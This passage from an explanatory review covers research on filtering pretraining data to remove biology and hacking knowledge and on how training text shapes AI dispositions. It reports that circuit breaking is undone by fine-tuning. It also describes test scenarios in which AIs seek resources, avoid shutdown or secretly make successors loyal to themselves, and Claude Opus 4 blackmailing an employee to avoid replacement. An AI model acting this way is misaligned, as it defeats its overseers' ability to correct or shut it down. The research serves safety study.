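Part of that remainder may not reflect knowledge of biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, and three larger models scored between 50% and 55% when the researchers showed them the answers without the questions. (The same shortcuts inflate any estimate that multiplies WMDP accuracy by compliance.) O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three models could answer that way. The multiple-choice column covers the other 868, which could still contain weaker shortcuts. The filtered models may also have kept some real knowledge, enough to recognise a right answer but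 not to rank it first unaided.

The unfiltered model hadn't learned very much either. The researchers trained it only until it reached 50% on the full set of biology questions, and it scored only 11 points above chance on the cloze test. So the filter removed nearly all of a small amount of knowledge. The largest Llama model that Dombrowski and colleagues tested scored about 85% on WMDP biology, and nobody has published a matched experiment on a model that scores that high.

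Filtering did little harm to other abilities. The strong filter lowered the score on MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects, by 1.7 points, and the weak filter barely lowered it. On one of the four general tests, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, the score rose from 47% to 54% under the weak filter. Removing biology should not obviously help with that, so differences of a few points in this table probably mean little in either direction. Standard tests could also miss damage to knowledge of specialised but legitimate biology.

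### Missing knowledge and hidden knowledge

A low score can mean that a model never learned the facts, or that it learned them but something keeps them out of its answers. To tell which, O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further and tracked how quickly the scores rose.

They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard added after pretraining. Circuit breaking trains small additions to the network to scramble the model's activations when it processes text on a forbidden subject and leave other activations alone. A second version also used latent adversarial training, in which researchers disturb the activations to push the model toward the unwanted output while training it to resist. Before any tampering, these safeguards did about as well as filtering, slightly better on multiple-choice tests and slightly worse on cloze tests, with similarly small losses in general ability.

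Filtering withstood further training better than circuit breaking did. The researchers fine-tuned every model on the papers behind the WMDP questions for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. All the models' scores rose, but the filtered models stayed below the original unfiltered model throughout. Circuit breaking lost its effect after a small amount of this training. Earlier safeguards of this type had also failed within several hundred steps.

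When fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia articles, models with circuit breaking soon regained their biology scores, while the scores of models pretrained on filtered data did not change. The articles can't have taught the answers, or the filtered models would have learned them too, so the models with circuit breaking must have had the knowledge since pretraining. Harmless fine-tuning can therefore undo circuit breaking by accident, but it can't supply the knowledge that filtering kept out of pretraining.

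O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the missing knowledge with false knowledge. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology papers with errors, some subtle and some glaring, and mixed the rewritten papers into the midtraining data. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the biology scores. The researchers suspect that even incorrect text about biology made the models better at exploiting shortcuts in the test.

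EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post on the same experiments, claims tamper resistance but not tamper robustness. O'Brien and colleagues concede in the paper that 10,000 fine-tuning steps is not a large amount, since anyone able to run 100 could run thousands more at little cost. They expect attackers to have more trouble getting good data. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous documents would need rarer expertise. This is a reasonable argument about poorly equipped attackers, but the researchers did not test how much data an attacker would need, or how good it would have to be.

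### Information supplied in the prompt

Filtering removes facts from a model's parameters, but the model can still use those facts when they appear in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the removed papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract in the prompt, but nearly matched the unfiltered model when it was included.

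This open-book test is easier than searching the web, because the prompt always contains the right passage and nothing misleading. Still, it shows that a filtered model with a search engine can give answers it could not give alone. The facts then come directly from the retrieved text, though pretraining gave the model the general ability to use it.

Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models did help. They then did poorly on these questions even when the prompt contained the answer, and the combination held up better than either method alone against prompts containing worked examples. The researchers therefore argue for layered defences, since filtering keeps the facts out of the parameters and circuit breaking interferes with using facts from the prompt. But circuit breaking is easy to undo, and every combination of defences failed when the researchers first fine-tuned the models on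 the removed subject and then supplied the abstracts.

A company that keeps its weights private could make use of the same weakness by training one filtered model and giving only vetted users, such as biosecurity laboratories, access to a database of the material that was filtered out.

In 2025 the researchers played down the search problem, arguing that a person with a search tool could look things up without the model. O'Brien (2026) has since withdrawn that argument, saying on the forum LessWrong that autumn that he had been thinking too much about the chatbots of the time. He knows how to code, but still gets "tremendous uplift" from Claude agents that run his experiments around the clock. By the same reasoning, a filtered model could greatly help somebody who already has the dangerous papers.

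He also worried that *Deep Ignorance* had made filtering look "too rosy", and that companies were treating it as a robust solution. In his view, an open-weight model would be safe only if nobody could make it learn the dangerous material or reason about it in context, and known techniques can't achieve that at any scale. The experimental result still holds, since the filtered models lacked the knowledge because they had not seen the documents. O'Brien changed his mind about how much protection this provides.

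### Anthropic's 2025 experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic reported a similar experiment in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They targeted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. They drew the filtered text from a larger pool so that both models could train on the same amount without the filtered one repeating documents. They described the models' size only as "medium".

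At their chosen setting, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each figure. Measured from chance, the fall is larger:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model kept about two thirds of the unfiltered model's lead over random guessing. Scores for prose, code and general knowledge did not drop significantly. Scores for harmless chemistry and biology, the subjects most at risk from an overly broad filter, did not drop significantly either. Results in mathematics were noisy.

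Anthropic's one-third reduction looks much weaker than the near-chance scores in *Deep Ignorance* mostly because the tests differed. On the full set of multiple-choice biology questions, before O'Brien and colleagues removed the ones with shortcuts, their unfiltered model scored 52.8% and the filtered ones 39.9% and 41.2%. By Anthropic's measure, those are reductions of 46% and 42%, so the two groups found effects of broadly similar size on similar questions. Anthropic's filter might also have looked stronger on a cloze test.

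Chen and colleagues also found it hard to choose a filter. They built six kinds of classifier and tested most of them on documents that language models had written for the purpose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of forbidden content, did best, and a small fine-tuned model came a close second. Yet when the researchers used both together to filter real pretraining text, a model trained on the filtered text did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained with no filter. They suggest that the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones, and they settled on the small model alone. They did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the lost knowledge.

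### Filtering single words instead of documents

Filtering out whole documents discards harmless text along with the dangerous part, and it can miss a dangerous sentence in an otherwise harmless document. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models were too small to have any dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove the models' medical knowledge without damaging their knowledge of biology.

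They first used a tool that breaks a model's activations into interpretable features to mark the tokens in a sample of text that strongly activated medical features. They used these labels to train a small classifier that needs little compute, then ran it on the whole pretraining corpus. In both versions of the method, the model is not trained to predict the medical tokens. One version leaves these tokens in the model's input, and the other replaces them with a placeholder.

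Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured each filtered model's error in predicting medical text, then calculated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. For the largest models, when the medical tokens were hidden, an unfiltered model needed less than a seven-thousandth of the filtered model's training computation. When whole documents were filtered out, it needed about a thirtieth. Both effects grew with model size.

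A figure like 7,000 overstates the practical difference, because it is based on the predictions that the method stops the model from learning. The other tests are more conservative. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored around chance with either token or document filtering. The models with token filtering answered common health questions correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. Biology scores fell slightly, and other subjects were unaffected.

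The researchers then fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until they caught up with the unfiltered model. The model with hidden tokens needed 13 times as much text to recover as a model whose medical knowledge had been suppressed after pretraining by a method called RMU. The model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU model. Under every method, though, larger models needed less retraining to recover, relative to the computation spent on pretraining them.

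A model may not need dangerous knowledge to refuse dangerous requests. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with hidden tokens declined about twice as many new health questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing more of the ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused both kinds at similar rates. Simple probes could separate medical tokens from others in the filtered models but were poor at separating neurology from infectious disease, so these models may recognise a missing subject only as unfamiliar. A developer would have trouble getting such a model to answer questions about one part of a filtered field and refuse those about another.

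### Knowledge in removable modules

To produce several versions of a model with different knowledge by filtering data, a company would need a separate training run for each filtered dataset. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a way to produce them all in a single run. AE Studio did the work in collaboration with Anthropic.

GRAM adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to each layer for every sensitive subject. On virology text, for example, the model makes its predictions using both its general parameters and the virology module. Training updates the module more often than the general parameters, which it sometimes freezes altogether, so most of what the model learns about virology ends up in the module. On general text, training sometimes switches on a randomly chosen module so that the model works with or without it. Deleting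 a module after training removes the model's knowledge of its subject.

The first test used children's stories on 48 topics. Removing the module for a topic left a model that performed almost identically to one trained without stories on that topic. The second test used 800-million-parameter models and four realistic subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. The training data included about 16 billion tokens of general text and roughly 40 million tokens (0.25%) for each sensitive subject. Anthropic reports that removing a module was about as effective as never having trained on the data.

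Fine-tuning on the removed subjects again showed the difference between missing and suppressed knowledge. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did. A model treated with MaxEnt, which suppresses knowledge after training, recovered nearly to the level of a model trained on all the data.

Filters have to work with imperfect labels, so Roland and colleagues tested the effect of deleting the labels from a random half of the data. Filtering treated the unlabelled virology as general text and left it in. GRAM kept all its modules active on unlabelled text, and much of the sensitive material still ended up in the right module, so deleting the modules removed more of it than filtering did. However, a real classifier's mistakes are more likely to cluster in particular kinds of document than to be random.

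Modules also make it possible to trace knowledge to its source with fewer training runs. A single run produces both a model that has learned the subject and an approximation of one that hasn't, and four modules can be kept or deleted in 16 combinations. But the researchers have not yet worked out how to turn such a model into an assistant, and Anthropic has not used the method in its production models. For open-weight models, the method helps only if the developer deletes the modules before release.

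### Facts that a model can work out

When O'Brien presented *Deep Ignorance* on LessWrong, one reader objected that a model could work out the missing facts from the general chemistry and physics it still knew. The reader argued that this takes the same reasoning that makes a model useful elsewhere, so no filter could prevent it without making the model worse at everything. The reader agreed that language models had so far been bad at such inventive work, but expected them to improve.

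The filtering experiments provide little evidence on this. Their models were small, and answering an exam question from memory is different from working out a procedure over many steps. One finding from Roland and colleagues does support the reader's view. They trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that larger filtered models were better at the removed subjects than smaller ones, even though they fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size. This may come partly from reasoning from related knowledge and partly from sensitive text that the labels missed. A large filtered model may therefore be better at a dangerous subject than a small unfiltered one. O'Brien himself now expects that aggressive filtering "may work for a time" but will not hold up as models improve.

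### Hacking skill and other kinds of harm

The best evidence concerns biology, where the dangerous material is mostly specialised facts. Hacking is a harder case because it draws on ordinary programming knowledge, which developers want their models to keep.

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot said it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of about 3 trillion parameters whose weights it planned to publish (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). The company removed cybersecurity data from the training text and the reinforcement learning environments. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model scored 81%, and a version without these measures scored 90.5%, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report.

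The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but the filtered model kept most of the ability and still beat its predecessor. O'Brien called the results "pretty weak". The filter may have missed a lot, or a model that is good at programming may need few examples of hacking to become good at that too. Moonshot changed the training text and the reinforcement learning together, so the comparison can't show how much of the loss came from the change in pretraining.

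Even in biology, these tests don't measure whether a model could guide a beginner through laboratory work, or whether a model trained on filtered data would find the information it lacked when running as an agent.

All of this evidence is about harm that depends on knowledge rather than on a disposition. In the ICLR conference version of *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) suggest that filtering works on technical knowledge because precise facts come from a small subset of documents. They suspect that tendencies such as toxicity are different, and that removing harmful examples from pretraining can sometimes make a model harder to train to behave well.

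## Hostile and misaligned tendencies learned in pretraining

A model needs no specialist knowledge to produce insults or bigotry. One that has learned to predict abusive forum posts can write similar posts, and one trained on many stories about treacherous computers may have learned to predict that an AI will be treacherous. Data filtering works less predictably on these dispositions than on knowledge of virology. Removing hostile text tends to make a base model less hostile, but in several experiments, models pretrained on more of it behaved better after further training.

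### Toxic text and base models

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes small models trained on BabyLM, a deliberately limited corpus in which 3.39% of sentences are toxic or hateful. Removing all of those sentences significantly reduced the models' bias and slightly reduced their general performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance about as much but reduced bias less, so the toxic sentences themselves were a source of the bias.

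The researchers also had Llama-3.3-70B rewrite the toxic sentences, but this reduced bias only a little, possibly because the rewriting model introduced its own biases. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports more success with another rewriting method, which substantially reduced toxic output and made the writing slightly worse. These results don't necessarily conflict, since the first experiment measured bias and the second measured toxic language.

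In experiments reported in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), removing toxic text from two web corpora made a model write less toxic text, but also made it worse at identifying toxicity. Filtering out low-quality pages instead made its output more toxic.

### Stories about AI

When a developer tells a model that it is an AI assistant, the model draws on the text about AIs in its training data. Much of that text, from science fiction to research papers, describes AIs that deceive people or resist being switched off. According to the hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment, models learn to expect AIs to behave this way and act accordingly. Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher, said the idea was still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

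In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training text about AI by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in that text. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The first model's data was unfiltered.

For the second model, the researchers removed nearly everything about AI. A blocklist flagged any document that named an AI company or a fictional villain such as HAL 9000, and any document that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills" or "dangerous". It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, much of it harmless, and the researchers replaced the flagged documents by repeating others.

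The third and fourth models were trained on the unfiltered data plus about 1% artificial text. Other language models wrote this text in forms such as news articles, research papers and film plots, each describing an AI in a high-stakes situation. The AI misbehaves in the third model's documents and behaves well in the fourth's. The documents also explain why the AI rejected the alternative, so the fourth model's training data included a good deal about the temptations to misbehave.

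To test the models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 scenarios, each with one acceptable and one misaligned action. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it adopt the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The misaligned action always offers something useful for many goals, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. Each model answered every question in eight formats, using four wordings with the two options in both orders.

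The artificial documents covered 2,671 of the scenarios, which came from articles and podcasts about AI safety. On these, the unfiltered base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. The model with added text about misbehaving AI chose it 51% of the time, and the model with added text about well-behaved AI 9%.

The other 1,503 scenarios came from a textbook, and the researchers wrote no documents about them. The rates on these scenarios were 40% for the unfiltered model, 22% for the filtered one and 6% for the one trained on text about good AI. The model trained on text about bad AI also scored 40%, so the extra misalignment text made no difference on scenarios it didn't cover.

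A model that picks at random chooses the misaligned action 50% of the time. So does a model that always picks the first option, because the researchers tested the options in both orders. The unfiltered model's 45% is close to that rate, and its choices were also the most affected by the order of the options, so the 45% may reflect confusion rather than a settled inclination to misbehave. Guessing is much less likely to produce the 9%.

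### After assistant training

The public rarely uses base models, so Tice and colleagues turned all four into assistants with the same shortened version of the Olmo 3 post-training recipe. It consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, then DPO on about 270,000 pairs of responses, with safety examples in both stages. With a system prompt telling the model to be "helpful, honest, and harmless", the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI.

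Other versions received the artificial text only during midtraining, or only in an extra 1 billion tokens at the very end. All rates below are for the scenarios from articles.

| Artificial text about AI | When the model read it | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, unfiltered | – | 44.7% | 33.5% |
| None, filtered | – | 30.9% | 27.7% |
| Misbehaving AI | Throughout | 50.8% | 20.9% |
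| Misbehaving AI | Midtraining only | 67.2% | 42.3% |
| Misbehaving AI | Last 1 billion tokens | 73.5% | 42.6% |
| Well-behaved AI | Throughout | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| Well-behaved AI | Midtraining only | 6.0% | 13.8% |
| Well-behaved AI | Last 1 billion tokens | 0.9% | 9.4% |

The rates of 67.2% and 73.5% are the best evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment here, because guessing would produce a rate near 50%. Text about good AI worked no matter when in training it was added, so developers can add it to an existing base model instead of starting again. Adding it lowered scores by 2 to 4 points on average across seven tests of general ability.

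The post-training may have left these tendencies in place partly because it hardly addressed them. Its safety examples mostly covered users asking for something harmful, whereas the test is about AIs that deceive or seek power. Tice and colleagues suggest that this mismatch is why some models got slightly worse during post-training. Training directly against deception might erase more of the difference between the models.

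Next, the researchers fine-tuned the finished assistants on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The models kept roughly the rates they had after post-training, even though this kind of harmless training can wear away refusal and might also have brought back the base models' tendencies.

The first version of *Alignment Pretraining*, posted on the Alignment Forum in December 2025, reported the opposite. After about 120 million tokens of further training, the unfiltered model and the one with misalignment text seemed to return to their base rates. The researchers presented this as evidence that post-training only covers up what models learn in pretraining. After a longer run with a slightly different mix of data, they withdrew the claim and wrote that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves".

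That episode is a good reason to be cautious about every figure in the table. Each model comes from a single training run, which cost about $35,000, and a different random seed could shift its rate by an unknown amount. The published error margins of one or two points cover only differences between the eight prompt formats.

The test is limited because choosing between two written options is much easier than carrying out a deception, and the model may pick the answer that sounds like the documents it read. The held-out textbook scenarios partly guard against the second problem, but they cover similar themes in the same format. Fiction, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, helped much less than documents written around the test scenarios. The text about good AI also left the models' scores on the "Big Five" personality traits mostly unchanged. It probably taught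 something fairly specific about how AIs act in dramatic situations.

Training on text about good AI also did not protect models from emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. All four models developed it.

### Better behaviour from worse text

The third row of the table is the oddest. The model that read about misbehaving AI throughout its training started out worse than the unfiltered model (51% against 45%) but was clearly better after identical post-training (21% against 34%). The order was the same under all four system prompts tested and on the textbook scenarios. We wouldn't expect this if bad text simply led to bad behaviour.

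The versions given the same kind of text late in training were worse than the unfiltered model, at 42% and 43%. In the first version of the experiment, the misalignment text also came only in midtraining, and the model was again worse after post-training, at 60% against 46% without a system prompt. So timing seems to matter a great deal.

But post-training lowered the rates of all three models with misalignment text by 25 to 31 points, compared with 11 for the unfiltered model and 3 for the filtered one. The late versions started with higher rates, which could explain their larger drops. That can't explain the drop of the model that started at 51%, only 6 points above the unfiltered one. The added text may make misbehaviour both more likely and easier to train away. The net effect would then depend on how strong the tendency is when post-training begins.

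Something else may also have affected that model. Its misalignment rate dropped sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, before any assistant training and while it was still being trained on text about misbehaving AI. Tice and colleagues have no explanation for this. They ran each condition only once, so the drop could be an accident of training, but they also point to an earlier experiment in which bad text had a similar effect.

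### Learning toxicity in order to remove it

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, training two models with different random seeds at each step.

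They then tried to make the models less toxic. Besides fine-tuning and DPO, they used steering, which pushes the model's activations away from the direction for toxicity while it writes. An automated rater scored the output from 0 to 100. These are the scores on prompts about minority groups, where lower is better:

| Treatment | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
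| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without treatment, the model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic than the model trained only on clean text. After any of the treatments, it was less toxic. The advantage was large for DPO and steering but under 2 points for supervised fine-tuning. It was largest when 4chan made up around 10% to 15% of the training data and shrank at higher proportions.

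Li and colleagues explain this by how a network stores concepts. A network has to represent far more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They define the entanglement of a concept as its greatest overlap with any other:

entanglement of concept i = max over all other concepts j of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Here vᵢ is the direction for concept i, scaled to length 1. The value is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. If the directions for toxicity and slang overlap heavily, pushing the model away from toxicity also pushes it away from slang, and a strong enough push damages its writing. If the two directions are nearly at right angles, a developer can suppress one and leave the other alone.

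The researchers first tested this in a tiny network that had to fit 12 artificial patterns into 4 dimensions. With N patterns and M dimensions, if all the patterns are as far apart as possible, the entanglement of each is at least

√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)) = √(8 / 44) ≈ 0.43

In practice, the average entanglement was around 0.8. When one group of patterns was rare in the training data, its entanglement was above average, and it fell toward the average as the researchers added examples of that group. By analogy, a model trained on very little toxic text may store toxicity in a direction shared with something more common.

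The evidence from the real models is less direct. It comes from probes, which identified toxic text slightly more accurately in the model trained with 25% 4chan data. The average improvement was about one percentage point, although a few parts of the network improved more, and steering acts on the parts where probes are most accurate. A more accurate probe shows that the model represents toxicity more clearly, but not how much the toxicity direction overlaps with others.

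One result fits badly with the explanation that toxicity is less entangled in the 4chan model. If it were, a given amount of steering should do less harm to the rest of the model's writing. But strong steering raised the 4chan model's error in predicting ordinary web text from 2.62 to 3.23, while the same setting raised the clean model's error only from 2.60 to 2.88. Weak steering raised the error equally in both. Weak steering still made the 4chan model less toxic than strong steering made the clean model, and did less damage. Perhaps steering works better on a concept that the model represents clearly, regardless of how much that concept overlaps with others.

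The models trained on more 4chan data also trained on more text in total, up to 25.7 billion tokens instead of 20.1 billion. A control with extra harmless text would have shown how much of the benefit came from the additional training.

For a model that no longer refuses, the results without treatment matter as much as the others, because the 4chan model is less toxic only while the treatment is in place. The operator applies steering while the model runs, so anyone who downloads the model can leave it out and have a model that is more toxic than if the developer had filtered the data. DPO changes the parameters, and whether its effect survives would depend on how someone removed the refusal and what else they damaged. Li and colleagues did not test refusal removal, but they did try adversarial prompts. Without steering, these produced harmful output from both models at least 80% of the time.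 With strong steering, the rate was 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the model trained with 10% 4chan data.

### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to teach a model about harm without teaching it to be harmful. They scored web documents for harmfulness from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained several 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections and rewritings of them. After instruction training that included safety examples, all the models rarely complied with harmful requests. A developer who tested them only at that stage would have had little reason to prefer one set of pretraining data over another.

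The differences appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unrelated to safety. The model pretrained on raw web text then complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and the one pretrained only on the safest documents (those scored 0) complied with 43.8%. Maini and colleagues think the second model had never seen enough harmful material to learn how to respond to it.

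They then added other kinds of text to the safest documents, one at a time. Moderately harmful documents, rewritten to explain the context and the dangers, lowered the rate to 33.6%. For the worst documents, they had a language model write dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely declines, which lowered the rate to 25.1%. Turning those dialogues into essays on why the requests were wrong lowered it to 20.0%.

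The last addition was a special marker that the researchers scattered through harmful passages during pretraining. The model learns to predict the marker near harmful text, so its probability can serve as a warning. While generating, a search procedure looks one token ahead and discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the marker. With markers in pretraining, the compliance rate after the mathematics training was about 8%. When the researchers introduced the markers only during instruction training, it was about 30%. (The search procedure is not part of the model's parameters, so a person running the model on their own computer could turn it off.)

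Safer pretraining also reduced harmful output in the base models, before any instruction training. When given the beginning of a harmful text to continue, the standard base model produced harmful content 44% of the time, compared with 11% for the safety-pretrained model.

These results are about harm on request, and largely about refusal. A model that has read thousands of polite refusals during pretraining has had much more practice at refusing, which may be why training on a little mathematics didn't remove the habit. Strengthening refusal is different from making a model less hostile, and the results don't show what the model would do if someone deliberately removed its refusal. The additions were also cumulative and made in a fixed order, so the essays might have had a larger or smaller effect without the refusals.

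In a follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) kept the data sources the same and changed only when these measures began. Starting them after 20% to 60% of pretraining, with only safe text before that, often gave the most robust models, especially after harmless fine-tuning. Starting them at the beginning worked better for steering the output during generation and let probes separate safe from harmful text more cleanly. As with the text about AI, the effect of the material depended on when it appeared in training.

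### Why filtering can backfire

*Safety Pretraining* measured compliance, whereas *Deep Ignorance* measured knowledge and found that filtered models gave fewer correct answers about dangerous biology. The two papers' results are compatible because filtering can lower a model's knowledge while raising its compliance.

Deleting text has a further weakness when the target is a disposition, because the model still has to do something in the situations the text described. A model that lacks a fact can only guess or say that it doesn't know, but a model trained on no text about an AI facing shutdown will still respond to a prompt that describes one, using whatever seems closest in the rest of its training text. This fallback is its pretraining prior, the behaviour it learned from pretraining text and uses where later training gave it no guidance. On questions about personality, the filtered model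 in *Alignment Pretraining* answered closer to random than the others, and Tice and colleagues suspect that it hadn't learned a clear picture of what an "AI system" was supposed to be like.

That would also explain why most of the benefit came from adding good examples, with little more from filtering out bad ones. Adding text about well-behaved AI to filtered data gave a base rate of 4%, compared with 9% when the same text was added to unfiltered data. After post-training with the helpful-and-harmless prompt, the rates were 7% and 9%.

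Still, the benefit of training on bad text is not well enough established to recommend it. In the BabyLM experiment, deleting such text reduced bias more than rewriting it did. But those models had no later stage of training in which knowledge of bigotry could have been useful. A developer deciding what to filter would have to run the whole training process, including whatever happens to the model after release, because the data that produces the best base model may not produce the best finished model.

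### Larger models and harder tests

The models in these experiments had no more than about 7 billion parameters, and none had the long reinforcement learning that developers now use for reasoning. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), Korbak, Raymond and colleagues tested the documents from *Alignment Pretraining* on a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI, one on 340 million about misbehaving AI and one on neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics, code and other questions, but gave them no safety training, so refusal training couldn't hide or distort the effects of the documents.

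On the two-choice scenarios, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original experiment and all three mostly chose well. Most of the differences disappeared on more realistic tests. In conversations, the copy that had read about good AI did better on a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone who plans to replace it, while the copy that had read about bad AI did better on a test of concern for people's long-term welfare. All three had about the same average scores on tasks where they acted as agents.

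In conversations, the copies trained on either kind of extra document did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that training on accounts of AI misbehaviour, even approving ones, may make the subject more salient to the model, so that it learns good behaviour faster during reinforcement learning. This resembles the explanation for the 4chan result, and nobody has yet shown either mechanism in a large model. Another possible explanation is that the copies had become better at recognising when they were being tested.

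These results show that a large effect on two-choice questions doesn't necessarily carry over to how a model behaves. They don't refute the original experiment, because the OpenAI team added the documents in a short separate stage and used much less text than the 5.5 billion tokens used for the versions trained on such documents throughout pretraining.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined how easily later training can override a disposition that a model has learned from documents. They invented a shipping business in which an AI assigns crews to trade runs, either by following a charter of fair rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both policies led to the same choice, so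 the examples couldn't teach it which policy to prefer. When they tested it on cases where the policies led to different choices, it followed the charter 90% of the time.

They then repeated the fine-tuning, but in 164 of the examples, or 2%, they made the cheapest crew the right answer and the charter's choice wrong. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time. When 2% of the examples for a model that had read about profit-seeking dispatchers favoured the charter, its profit-seeking choices also fell, from 92% to 46%.

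So documents can determine how a model behaves in situations that later examples don't cover, but a few clear examples can outweigh a great many documents. This may be why the effects in *Alignment Pretraining* lasted through post-training that rarely dealt with power-seeking or deception. It also suggests that a hostile tendency from pretraining could be easy to correct if the developer knows about it and has the right examples. However, the shipping task is artificial, and most of the results come from single runs. Baines and colleagues also mention that Anthropic has reported more lasting benefits from documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow.

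Detecting such a tendency may be the harder part. The difference between the two charter-trained models, one at 90% and the other at 13%, showed only in their choices of crew. In conversation, they gave much the same answers. Both could recite the charter, and their answers favored following rules over making a profit at similar rates.

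## How much safety training a model had and what it covered

A tendency from pretraining reaches users only if later training leaves it in place. People often explain whether it remains by how much safety training the model had, which can mean four different things. Amount is the number of examples or graded responses. Coverage is the range of situations in them. Quality is how good the example answers are, including whether they give reasons. Depth is how far into an answer the training changes what the model would write. A model can have had a lot of safety training by one of these measures and very little by another.

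### Amount

The amount of safety training is easy to count, but it predicts a model's safety less well than one might expect. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) collects results from several attempts to make reasoning models safer after their release. In one, fine-tuning on 1,000 carefully chosen examples raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average safety rate on four tests from 45.4% to 93.3%. The Olmo 3 reasoning model of the same size had nearly 90,000 safety prompts in supervised fine-tuning alone.

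The researchers also ran their own experiment on VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model. One method created 30 slightly altered copies of the model at each step, graded their answers and moved the model's parameters toward those of the copies that scored best. With 30 training prompts, half of them harmful, it lowered the share of unsafe responses from 15.4% to 9.9%. A more common form of reinforcement learning, with 1,000 prompts, left the share at 15.2%.

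The methods differed, so these results don't show that 30 prompts are better than 1,000. The run with 30 prompts also used more graded responses, 90,000 compared with 19,200 for the run with 1,000 prompts. Each result comes from a single training run, and the same model graded both the training and the test.

### Blackmail and the gaps in Claude 4's training

The best-documented case of poor coverage is Anthropic's Claude 4 family. In 2025 Anthropic put models from many developers into fictional workplaces that gave them a chance to misbehave. In the best-known scenario, a model that handles a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. According to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's short public account of its later research, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of trials, although nobody in the scenario asked it to.

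The longer technical account, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considers three explanations:

1. Anthropic's training for good behaviour was accidentally rewarding this.
2. Training for other purposes, such as coding skill, had generalised badly.
3. The safety training had gaps, and in situations that it didn't cover, the model fell back on its pretraining prior.

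Kutasov and colleagues now think that gaps in safety training were largely responsible for Claude 4's behavior in the blackmail test. Nearly all of the model's safety data consisted of ordinary chats in which it had no tools. That had been enough for a chatbot, but in the test the model acts as an agent. They suggest that the model took the test prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go.

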